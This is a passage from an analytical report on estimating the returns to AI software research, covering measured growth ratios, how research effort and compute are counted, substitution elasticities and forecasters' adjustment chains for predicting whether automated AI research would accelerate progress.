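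Tadepalli estimates the capability return at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and the efficiency return at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He based the capability estimate on the growth of METR's time horizon, which has doubled every four to seven months, and an assumption about how common very long tasks are. He based the efficiency estimate on rates from earlier studies. The efficiency return was smaller than the capability return in 80% of his simulations, and progress kept accelerating in 49%.

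That 49% depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth kept accelerating, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Knowing this growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

Tadepalli's model depends on how fast AI becomes cheaper to run on tasks it can already do. Some of the studies he draws on, including those by Erdil and Besiroglu and by Ho and colleagues, measured efficiency gains in training instead, so his result that efficiency is the likely bottleneck is less secure than the 80% suggests. He also leaves out the computing power that companies need for training and experiments, so the model can't show whether a shortage of computing power for either would stop an acceleration.

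Ho's tenfold rate measures the fall in the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Much of it reflects post-training, which has also given AI models new abilities. A forecaster who substitutes it for the efficiency rate in this model, and then adds the growth of the time horizon as capability, may count some improvements twice.

### The acceleration of 2026

Nearly all these estimates assume a steady rate. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, a rare record from inside a leading company. OpenAI measured the losses on part of its own code that the models had not seen in training. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of the models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February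 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

This does not mean that software efficiency grew seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company trains with more computing power. Converting loss into efficiency also requires knowing the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach. The floor is above zero because no model can predict text perfectly, but OpenAI says that it doesn't know the value. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to effective compute raised to the power −0.1. Reducing the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would then take six times as much effective compute if the floor were zero, but 95 times as much if it were 0.5. In either case, each equal drop in loss takes more effective compute than the last, so a straight line through the losses doesn't represent a constant rate of software progress.

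Pretraining loss also doesn't capture the progress that companies made outside pretraining. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives figures from a reply by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning during post-training, which doesn't affect pretraining loss, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

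The slow period therefore understates how fast OpenAI's software improved overall. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning models. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found strong evidence of an acceleration driven by reasoning models in three of four capability measures. That report appeared in April, so capabilities had already sped up while loss was still nearly flat. A constant rate fits neither loss nor capabilities well, and the two changed pace at different times.

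OpenAI attributes the break in the loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in small part to automation, although AI has already contributed to the design of its most recent models. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power that had built up in the meantime. This explanation fits the nearly flat losses before the break better than a sudden improvement in research would. Mowshowitz reports doubts about the measurement, including a possible artefact suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord and a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, but he considers an artefact unlikely. The change in tokens came with GPT-4o, so it can't explain a break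 in 2026.

The explanations affect estimates of *r* differently. If the break came from larger training runs, it is weak evidence about software progress. If software progress sped up while research effort grew steadily, the Jones equation implies that progress had been below its balanced rate, and a growth ratio from the years before 2026 would underestimate *r*. If OpenAI released two years of delayed research together, neither period gives a usable rate by itself. Dividing the 2026 gains by that year's growth in research effort would wrongly attribute the two earlier years' work to the 2026 researchers.

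## Measuring research effort, and whether to count computing power

Estimating *r* also requires a growth rate for research effort, which nobody records directly. Analysts instead count paper authors, company staff, money, tests or computing power, and the result can depend on which they choose. If AI software improves 2.7-fold a year, a research workforce that doubles every year gives a growth ratio of 1.43, while one that triples gives 0.90. Estimates of staff growth at the leading AI companies span that range.

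AI companies have had several times more computing power each year, so an analyst who measures research effort by counting only people credits those people with all the progress the extra chips made possible. In the scenario forecasters want to predict, AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, so added chips would no longer contribute to progress.

### What analysts count

Cunningham and colleagues collected the figures for company staff and AI chips in the table below. The figure for OpenAI's spending comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

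| Research input | Growth per year | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of changes to Stockfish | 23% | the developers' thinking |
| Authors of computer vision papers, 2012–2022 | 1.9-fold | unpublished company research, computing power |
| Staff of leading AI companies, 2023–2025 | 2- to 3-fold | outside research, computing power |
| AI chips worldwide, by computing power | 3.3-fold | researchers |
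| OpenAI's spending on computing power since late 2022 | 3.7-fold | researchers, changes in chip prices |

A count of authors depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the field. Suppose 100 people work on a new subject within a field of 10,000. Ten years later, the field has 20,000 people, 3,100 of them work on the new subject, mostly because they switched to it, and the software is ten times as efficient. The growth ratio is 0.67 if the analyst counts only the people working on the new subject, whose number rose 31-fold, and 3.3 if the analyst counts the whole field, which only doubled. Erdil and colleagues point out that an analyst studying a chess engine could count the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs.

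Ideally, the count would include everyone whose work contributed to the progress, but ideas cross between fields. For example, many language models use residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a neural network and were inspired largely by work in computer vision. A count of papers on language leaves out the computer vision researchers, and a count of OpenAI's staff leaves out the academics whose work the company uses. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would raise *r*. But they also say that ideas from outside the companies may not work at the scale of the largest models, which is a reason to leave academic research out.

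Head counts are also flawed because they include employees who don't do research. If a company builds up a sales department as it grows, its total staff increases faster than its number of researchers, so a growth ratio based on total staff is too low.

In principle, the data could show which input series is best. Erdil and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, a series should predict progress better than no input series. Of the six cases they studied, only Stockfish demonstrably met this standard. But the Stockfish series counts tests, which use computing time, rather than people. Its *r* of 0.82 is therefore closer to a return on experiments than to a return on thinking, and is weak evidence of what more developers could achieve with the same computers.

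### How much computing power goes into research

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. About 10% of this paid for the final training runs of the models OpenAI released. The other 90% paid for experiments, basic research, generating artificial training data, and models that the company never released, though analysts often describe all of it as experiments. The total is partly a guess, because OpenAI spread some of its research costs over several years and Epoch AI had to assume how many.

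The pattern also appears at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same calculation from the companies' stock-market filings. Final training runs took 22.6% of research computing costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

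For *r*, the growth of experimental computing power matters more than its share, but there is no good series for that growth. Cunningham and colleagues use the growth of AI chips as a whole, 3.3-fold a year, which works only if experiments take a constant share of the chips. If companies devote a growing share to serving customers, computing power for experiments grows more slowly. Company budgets have the same limitation. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but that total doesn't show how much is for experiments.

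### The error from leaving computing power out

Suppose that research input combines labour *L* and computing power for experiments *C*:

I = L^α C^(1−α)

The weight α says how much labour matters. At α = 0.5, doubling labour alone raises research input by 41%, and so does doubling computing power alone. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. The growth rate of *I* is the weighted average α g_L + (1−α) g_C, so in balanced growth

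r = g_A / (α g_L + (1−α) g_C)

This is the return when labour and computing power grow together. If computing power stops growing, each doubling of labour achieves only α times as much, and the return falls to α × r. An analyst who ignores computing power reports g_A/g_L instead. Dividing that figure by α × r gives the size of the error:

overstatement = 1 + ((1−α)/α) × (g_C/g_L)

If α = 0.5 and labour and computing power grow at the same rate, the factor is 2. Dividing a measured value of 1.4 by 2 gives 0.7, which is below the threshold.

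Computing power has probably grown faster than staff. If chips grow 3.3-fold a year and staff twofold, g_C/g_L is log 3.3 / log 2, or 1.72, and the factor is 2.7, which lowers the measured 1.4 to 0.51. The result also depends on α, the labour weight. With α at one third and the growth rates that Ho and Whitfill use for OpenAI (3.7-fold for computing power and 2.3-fold for staff), the factor is about 4.

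Part of this error comes from mismeasuring the input, and part from holding computing power fixed. The first part disappears if the input series already reflects computing power. Ho and Whitfill treat the number of published papers as a stand-in for labour and computing power combined, so they multiply their estimates only by the labour weight, which is one third. This puts all the central values below 1. If papers track the number of people more closely than the number of experiments, the correction should be larger.

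### Weighting inputs by their cost

The weights can come from company budgets. If the last dollar spent on chips produced more research than the last dollar spent on salaries, a company would do better to move money from salaries to chips. A company that has finished making such moves gets the same from both. If it spends two thirds of its budget on computing power, then 1% more computing power costs twice as much as 1% more staff, so it must also add twice as much research. Each input's weight therefore equals its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues write this as

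g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

where *R* is research input and each *S* is a share of research spending. *L* is human labour, *E* is computing power for experiments, and *K* is computing power for running AI systems that help with the research.

Ho and Whitfill guess that OpenAI spends between 59% and 75% of its research money on computing power, and use 67%. With that weight, the combined input of staff and computing power grows 3.2-fold a year, compared with 2.3-fold for staff alone, which lowers *r* by about a quarter. Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose weights by assuming that staff and chips both grow about threefold a year, so any weighted average of the two also grows threefold. This works only while both keep growing. Once computing power is fixed, *r* has to be multiplied by labour's share of research spending, which Ho and Whitfill guess is between 25% and 41%.

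Budgets are good evidence only if companies spend their research money well. A company may buy chips ahead of need, or be unable to train new staff as fast as it can rent computers. Cunningham and colleagues say that even then, the budget shares show what the company believes each input is worth.

They also describe a shortcut, which is to subtract price growth from the growth of the whole research budget. But no existing price index suits AI research, because the price of computing power falls quickly while wages do not. If a company tripled its spending on chips while the price of computing power fell by 30%, it would get 4.3 times as much computing power, and an analyst who looked only at dollars would miss much of the increase.

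The third input, AI that works inside the companies, is the least known. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on it. They cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The effect on research input depends on the share it reached. If AI coding went from 0.1% to 10% of the research budget and the company kept its other inputs the same, research input would rise by about 11%. If it went from 0.001% to 0.1%, research input would hardly change. Both calculations value AI's work at its cost, so they miss the gain when a newer model does more for the same money.

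Leaving AI labour out of research effort makes *r* too high for recent years. This matters less for Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, because their figure for software progress dates from 2024, when companies probably still used little AI labour.

### Cheaper experiments

Eth and Davidson answer the objection that researchers need computing power for experiments by arguing that better software reduces how much each experiment needs. If a training method were efficient enough to train a system the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. As software improved, a fixed stock of chips would support more experiments every year.

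In the equation above, the number of experiments replaces *C*. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind, so research input doubles whatever the weights are. The return is then *r* again instead of α × *r*, and it rises from 0.7 back to 1.4 in the example with equal growth.

This holds only if experiments don't have to get larger as frontier models do. If every doubling of efficiency is used to test models that are twice as demanding, the number of experiments stays the same and the return stays at 0.7.

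Past software improvements also reduced the computing power each experiment needed, so it matters what researchers did with the computing power this freed up. The table assumes that α = 0.5, that staff and computing power grow at the same rate, and that software grows 1.4 times as fast as either.

| Experiments in the past | Experiments on a fixed stock of chips | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Became more demanding as software improved | Continue to do so | 0.7 |
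| Became more demanding as software improved | Stay as demanding as they are | 1.4 |
| Stayed equally demanding, so their number grew with software too | The same | 0.82 |
| Only runs near the size of the largest model counted, and their number was constant | The same | 1.4 |

The third row is a problem for Eth and Davidson's reply. If experiments that needed less computing power were already speeding up research in the past, the historical record includes that benefit, and a forecaster who adds it counts it twice. The return changes from 0.7 to 0.82, but under these assumptions the correction can never move it across 1. The reply has its full effect only if researchers used to put the saved computing power into more demanding experiments and could stop doing so.

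There is some evidence that small experiments could stand in for large ones. Eth and Davidson mention that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable past innovations saved far more on large training runs than on small ones, which makes it risky to judge an idea by small experiments alone.

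The last row concerns the objection that only experiments near the frontier really matter. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer such experiments than ten years ago. It adds that progress has not slowed. (Forethought is the research organisation that published Eth and Davidson's paper.) In the Cobb-Douglas equation, if the number of these experiments stayed constant, growth in labour accounts for all the growth in research input, and the simple ratio of software growth to staff growth is correct. If the number fell, even that ratio is too low. But this conclusion assumes that extra researchers can always make up for missing experiments to the same degree.

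### Can researchers replace computing power?

More researchers might design experiments better and stop unpromising ones early, or they might soon have nothing to do but wait for results. Economists distinguish these cases using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, companies use σ percent more computing power per employee. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. In the Cobb-Douglas equation, σ = 1.

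Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from the business database PitchBook, wages from financial statements and job postings, and the price of computing power from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. They assumed that AI did no research work of its own before 2025.

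If companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and computing power, then

log(C/L) = constant + σ log(w/p)

where *w* is the wage and *p* the price of computing power. Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation, allowing each company its own constant, and got a σ of 2.58. Computing power had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. With a σ of 2.58, halving its relative price would lead a company to use six times as much per employee.

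Their other equation counts experiments near the frontier instead of raw computing power. As training runs get larger, each of these experiments needs more computation, so the equation has an additional term for *T*, the computing power used in training:

log(C/L) = constant + σ log(w/p) + (1−σ) log T

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make the inputs perfect complements. The price of a near-frontier experiment had risen faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on such experiments, as one would expect if researchers can't do without them.

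Chance does not explain the contradiction. With standard errors of 0.66 and 0.42, which allow for guesswork in the data, the first estimate's 95% confidence interval is entirely above 1 and the second's is entirely below 1. The answer depends on which equation is right. Whitfill and Wu note that the first equation has better data, but that adding training computation shouldn't have changed its result if it were correct.

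The data for the second equation have a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research computing power, so they set it at one third of training computing power for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's 2024 budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing that year as on final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimate of σ, because it would change only the constant in the equation. But with *C* fixed at one third of *T*, the same quantity is on both sides of the second equation and cancels out. The estimate of σ then depends only on whether companies had fewer employees when wages were high relative to chip prices, for a given amount of training computation. That is very indirect evidence on whether researchers can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate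 could be badly wrong if the one-third ratio has changed over time.

The condition for runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips depends on σ. According to Whitfill and Wu, if σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and *r* must be above 1. If σ equals 1, *r* times labour's weight must be above 1. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning ideas would have to get easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible.

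Both estimates are hard to accept at face value. A σ of 2.58 implies that enough researchers could make progress with no computing power for experiments, while a σ of zero implies that adding a million brilliant researchers would not speed up progress unless the number of experiments also rose.

### When *r* falls as AI labour grows

If σ is below 1 and computing power is fixed, extra labour can raise research input only up to a ceiling. With labour and computing power weighted equally, the equation becomes

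I = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Setting *C* to 1 and letting *L* grow without limit gives the ceiling, which Forethought treats as the maximum speed of software progress relative to today's, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

| σ | ρ | Greatest speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times today's |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 102 times |
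| 1 | 0 | no limit |

When labour and computing power are complements (σ below 1), a single value of *r* can't describe the whole process. The return to labour with computing power fixed is *r* multiplied by the percentage by which research input rises when labour rises by 1%. That percentage is always α in the Cobb-Douglas equation, but with σ below 1 it shrinks as labour becomes plentiful.

Suppose *r* is 3 when research labour and computing power grow together, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 0.83. If labour contributes half at first, the return with fixed computing power starts at 1.5 and progress accelerates. The return falls to 1 by the time AI labour has grown 32-fold, which ends the acceleration, and to 0.6 after a 1,000-fold increase. With σ at 0.71, the acceleration ends after a sixfold increase. A forecaster who measured 1.5 at the start and treated it as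 constant would predict that progress would accelerate forever.

The usual evidence for a low σ comes from other industries. One study of American manufacturing put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7, and economists' estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Forethought argues that the value for AI research is probably closer to 1. The manufacturing studies compare situations in which the ratio of labour to capital differs about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. These studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI workers would get smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Studies that cover longer periods tend to find higher values, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise. AI systems might reorganise their own work within days.

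Forethought also finds the low ceilings implausible. It thinks unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers could probably speed up software progress at least tenfold, because they would have many ways to save computation, such as running smaller experiments and writing better code. It therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to σ between 0.83 and 1. This range rests on Forethought's judgement of what such researchers could do, informed by conversations with AI researchers.

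Differences within this range are noticeable before AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold, although Forethought considers them small until then. With equal weights, 1,000 times as much labour makes research 32 times as fast if σ is 1, but only ten times as fast if σ is 0.83. If better software also reduces the computing power experiments need, and experiments don't have to become more demanding, the ceiling rises as software improves and σ matters much less.

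## How forecasters adjust a measured value before using it

There is no record of AI systems doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so forecasters adjust an *r* measured in a field such as computer vision to account for the differences. Their adjustments are as large as the gaps between the measurements. Davidson and Houlden, for example, nearly triple their starting value and then cut the result by 70%.

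### Eth and Davidson's range

Eth and Davidson collected evidence on how fast different kinds of AI software improve. Efficiency doubled in 25 days for systems that play the video game Dota, in four to six months for machine translation, and in 16 months for image recognition. For language models they chose six months, roughly halfway between two figures they consider biased. One is the eight-month doubling time for training efficiency, which leaves out post-training. The other is the halving time of about four months for the cost of running a model, which also reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins.

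For *r*, the forecasters give computer vision's 1.4 more weight than the other values from Erdil and colleagues, which range from 0.8 for chess to 3.5 for SAT solvers. They also include a rough value of 4 for algorithms in general, calculated by dividing annual growth in efficiency (28%) by annual growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees (about 7%). In a survey by Sherry and Thompson (2021), the median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. The 7% is based on the United States between 1970 and 2014, when programming jobs grew 12-fold and computer science degrees grew 20- to 25-fold.

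This value could easily have been very different. Nearly half of the algorithm families hardly improved, so the median family was among the slowest of those that did. With a few more stagnant families in the survey, the median would have been near zero, and so would *r*. The 7% also covers everyone who programs for a living, not just those who work on better algorithms. Eth and Davidson themselves advise taking the result with "an especially large grain of salt".

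Eth and Davidson then make two upward adjustments. Combining better training methods with post-training and techniques that make a model run faster might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency measures mostly miss, might double it again. Applying both factors in full to 1.4 would give 5.6, but they settle on a range of about 1 to 4.

To account for holding hardware fixed, they halve both ends of the range, to 0.5 and 2. They expect *r* to be near the bottom if progress needs large experiments, and near the top if developers can make a lot of progress with prompting and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps). The halving is a judgement, and it matters a great deal because the whole range was at or above 1 before it, and 1 is now the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

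### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

Davidson and Houlden needed a central value for a simulation, so they assigned a number to each adjustment. The factors in the table follow from the values of *r* they report after each step.

| Step | Factor | *r* afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | | 1.4 | growth data and a prior |
| Better training makes AI more capable | 2 | 2.8 | small experiments, studies of people |
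| Post-training adds further gains | 1.45 | 4 | judgement |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 0.75 | 3 | judgement |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | 9/16 | 1.7 | two measured doubling times |
| Returns worsen before full automation | 0.7 | 1.2 | an assumed ceiling on software |

The factor of 2 converts training efficiency into an equivalent number of AI copies. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model on the same chips. The better model gets more done with each unit of computation. It also takes about 1.4 times less computation to run, which is equivalent to another half a doubling in the number of copies. Small machine learning experiments suggest a total of about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden trust the experiments more and choose 2.

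The forecasters have no measurement for post-training. It might matter a lot, because it can let a model think faster, but the gains might also run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. They raise *r* from 2.8 to 4.

They take off only a quarter to account for the fixed supply of computing power, because they think the most important experiments are those near the frontier, whose number has not grown. Post-training experiments also need less computing power. Elsewhere, their model gives labour and computing power equal weight. With those weights, the formula for omitted computing power justifies a cut of a quarter if the number of useful experiments grew a third as fast as the number of researchers, or a half if both grew equally fast.

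The next step adjusts for growth in the size of the hardware, rather than the number of experiments. More chips let researchers look for algorithms that work only at previously untried scales, and they may have found the easy ones first at each new scale. On fixed hardware, they would have no new scales to explore. Davidson and Houlden estimate the effect by comparing the two doubling times for image recognition, 16 months at a fixed level of accuracy and nine months for the field as a whole, and multiply *r* by 9/16.

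This factor is based on data, but the data don't quite fit its purpose. The hardware needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy shrinks as software improves, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that progress on truly fixed hardware might be somewhat faster. Both doubling times also come from training image-recognition systems, yet the factor reduces the gains from post-training too. If Davidson and Houlden had used the 16-month figure from the start, the first value would have been 0.8 and this step would have been unnecessary.

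The last step lowers *r* because software will have improved further by the time AI can do all the research. Davidson and Houlden assume that software can improve tenfold about ten more times, and that *r* falls by the same amount each time until it reaches zero. *r* starts at 1.7, so each tenfold improvement lowers it by 0.17. Pretraining algorithms improve tenfold about every two years, so Davidson and Houlden allow for three tenfold improvements by 2030 and subtract 0.5 from *r*.

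In a draft posted online before the paper, Davidson allowed for six orders of magnitude, which would have lowered *r* by 1.02, to 0.7. He reduced the drop to about 0.5 because of post-training, but left a placeholder instead of an explanation.

Davidson and Houlden put a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around their final value of 1.2, a factor of three in each direction. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so 58% of it is above 1. Their conclusion that progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate at first therefore follows directly from the median and the width of the range, both of which depend on judgement.

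The separate exponents rest on even less evidence. Davidson and Houlden set λ to 0.6 and say they know of no good evidence about it. They assume that thinking work accounts for half of software progress, so α is 0.5. The β of 0.25 is the value that makes λα/β equal to 1.2. In the simulation they draw *r* and λα independently and let β adjust, so β ranges from about 0.04 to 1.5. They argue that the best evidence concerns *r*, so if λα is high, β must be high too.

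### Changing one step at a time

The table repeats the calculation with other values for the adjustments, treating the last step as a factor of 0.7 unless it changes.

| Change | Final *r* |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| Capability gains follow the machine learning experiments alone (1.7) | 1.0 |
| Capability gains follow the human studies alone (2.5) | 1.5 |
| Post-training adds nothing | 0.8 |
| Fixed computing power for experiments costs half | 0.8 |
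| Fixed scale of hardware costs nothing | 2.1 |
| Software improves by six factors of ten before full automation | 0.7 |
| Post-training adds nothing, and fixed scale costs nothing | 1.5 |
| Machine learning experiments alone, and fixed computing power costs half | 0.7 |

Lowering any one factor by a sixth is enough to bring *r* down to 1. None of the steps is known that precisely.

Uncertainty in the initial measurement affects the result as much as the adjustments do. The 90% interval for computer vision, from 0.82 to 2.42, would give a final *r* between 0.7 and 2.1, the same range as changing one adjustment at a time in the table. Better data on computer vision would therefore still leave much of the uncertainty.

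A higher median raises the forecast chance of an initial acceleration. If Davidson and Houlden had kept their threefold margins, that chance would have been about 40% with a median of 0.8 and about 84% with a median of 2.1.

### Returns that fall towards a ceiling

In the simulation, *r* keeps falling in the same way after AI has taken over the research, which limits how long an acceleration can last. If *r* starts at r₀ and falls in a straight line, it reaches 1 after software has covered this share of the distance to the ceiling:

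1 − 1/r₀

For an r₀ of 1.2, the share is one sixth. The median distance in the simulation is 11 factors of ten. Progress therefore speeds up over the first 1.8 of them, roughly a 70-fold gain in training efficiency, and then slows down. For an r₀ of 3.6, it speeds up over about eight factors of ten. A higher *r* thus makes the acceleration last longer, as well as making it steeper.

Estimates of the distance to the ceiling are mostly guesswork. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10^28 operations to train, compared with an estimated 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. Based on this gap, they allow 2 to 6 factors of ten for catching up with human learning. They then consider ways to learn more efficiently than people do. Better-chosen data might improve efficiency by a factor of 3 to 300, improvements to the brain's own learning algorithm by 3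 to 30, and closer coordination between minds by 3 to 10. With several more items, these gains come to between 4 and 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of that range to 10 in case some of the gains overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 for catching up gives a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten.

Eth and Davidson point out that the sooner full automation arrives, the less *r* will have fallen. If it arrived two years after Davidson and Houlden's paper, for example, the last step would subtract only 0.17 and leave *r* at 1.5. But *r* falls in this calculation only because software improves, so the effect of a delay depends on how fast software is improving. If software improved tenfold every year, as Anson Ho guesses, five of the ten remaining factors of ten would be used up after five years, and *r* would have fallen from 1.7 to 0.85. Faster software progress raises a growth ratio measured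 today, but it also means software reaches its ceiling sooner.

Training time can slow an acceleration further without changing *r*. As progress gets faster, developers can't keep spending months on each new model. In one variant of their simulation, Davidson and Houlden assume that training runs must take half as long each time the pace doubles, so each doubling of the pace requires one extra doubling of software. With their median values, the pace doubles after 21 doublings of software instead of 20, which makes little difference. With the highest values of *r* and λα in their range, it doubles after 3.3 instead of 2.3, which slows the acceleration considerably.

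### Where Greenblatt and Davidson part

Before the paper appeared, Davidson compared estimates online with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt estimated that language model software was improving about 3.5-fold a year while computing power grew fourfold. He also estimated that the number of people working on the models, adjusted for quality, was doubling each year, but he counted this as a 1.6-fold increase because people working in parallel get in each other's way. Based on polls and his own guesses, he thought researchers would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. That implies a weight of 0.4 for computing power and 0.6 for labour.

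His first calculation contained a mistake, which another participant corrected by using growth rates:

r = 0.6 × log 3.5 / (0.4 × log 4 + 0.6 × log 1.6) ≈ 0.9

If software had improved fourfold a year instead of 3.5-fold, the result would have been 0.99. Greenblatt had assumed that doubling training efficiency was equivalent to about one doubling of AI labour. Davidson argued that it was equivalent to about two, because the models also get smarter. Greenblatt came to think this more likely, and it doubles the original result to 1.8.

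The two calculations can then be set side by side.

| | Greenblatt | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Software growth divided by labour growth | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Capability gains | × 2 | × 2 |
| Post-training | already included | × 1.45 |
| Computing power for experiments | ÷ 3 | ÷ 1.3 |
| Fixed scale of hardware | no adjustment | × 9/16 |
| Returns worsen over time | no adjustment | × 0.7 |
| Result | 1.8 | 1.2 |

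Forecasters disagree about which field to start from. Davidson chose computer vision because he thought it had the best data. Greenblatt preferred language models because they are closer to what forecasters care about. He acknowledged that he was estimating the models' progress by eye and didn't know the companies' exact staff numbers or costs, whereas computer vision has benchmarks and known training costs.

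Forecasters differ most in how they adjust for experiments. In setting weights, Greenblatt treats the fourfold growth in computing power as fourfold growth in experiments. Davidson replied that experiments near the frontier needed about four times as much computing power each year, so their number had hardly grown. He allowed that smaller experiments might keep some of their value, in which case the actual growth is somewhere between the two estimates.

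Greenblatt made no adjustment for the fixed scale of hardware. He accepted that returns probably worsen as software approaches its limits, but he expected most of the decline to come late, as he thought it had with semiconductors. He would therefore subtract less for the years before full automation. Davidson thought Greenblatt might be right about semiconductors if their distance from the limit is measured against the minimum energy that physics requires for computation. Applying Davidson's last two factors to Greenblatt's 1.8 would give 0.7, and Davidson's calculation would give 3 without them.

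Davidson and Greenblatt also disagreed about λ. Davidson suggested 0.4. Greenblatt objected that, at this value, 1,000 average researchers would achieve only as much as one average researcher working 16 times as fast. His own median estimate was about 0.55. The published paper uses 0.6.

Greenblatt initially put the chance that software alone could sustain a runaway acceleration at 50%, then raised it to about 60%. Davidson and Houlden give the same figure, but the two estimates are not directly comparable. Greenblatt asked whether software could improve at least 500-fold beyond its existing trend, while Davidson asked only whether *r* would be above 1 at the moment of full automation. Davidson's estimate had also changed a lot since an earlier analysis, in which he guessed an *r* of about 3 and considered anything from 0.5 to 6 plausible.

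### Guesses in a formal model

A critic of the paper objected online that its model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. He asked, for instance, why better data should make learning at most 300 times as efficient and not three million times. He also noted that many of the estimates came from asking a handful of people. He worried most that readers who saw a 40-page paper with equations and simulations would think its forecast had more evidence behind it than it did.

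Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because he looks at each input from several angles. Writing the assumptions down lets other people replace them and see what changes. He agreed that the ceiling was especially poorly grounded. He had estimated it by interviewing people about possible improvements and asking them to guess how large those would be. He thought he had probably understated the uncertainty, and added a warning to the paper that its results depend heavily on guesswork and subjective judgement.

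The critic's point about the ceiling applies to *r* as well as to the size of the explosion, because the last step in calculating *r* depends on the ceiling. That step would leave *r* at about 1.4 if software had 20 factors of ten left instead of ten, and at about 0.7 if it had five. So the ceiling, the least certain number in the paper, can by itself determine whether progress speeds up at all. Davidson's defence holds for the range of 0.4 to 3.6, which is too wide to imply precision. It is less convincing for the estimate of 1.2, which other writers can easily quote without the range.

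### Research taste in place of efficiency

In its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forecasting group AI Futures Project tries to avoid converting efficiency into research labour by focusing on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The group expects better taste to be the main cause of any acceleration, because once AI writes all the code, a project's progress depends mostly on its limited supply of experiments and how much it learns from each one.

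Research effort in the model is taste multiplied by the number of experiments. Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. If the computing power for training and the number of experiments both stay fixed, research effort grows in proportion to S^m, where *S* is software efficiency. The Jones equation then becomes

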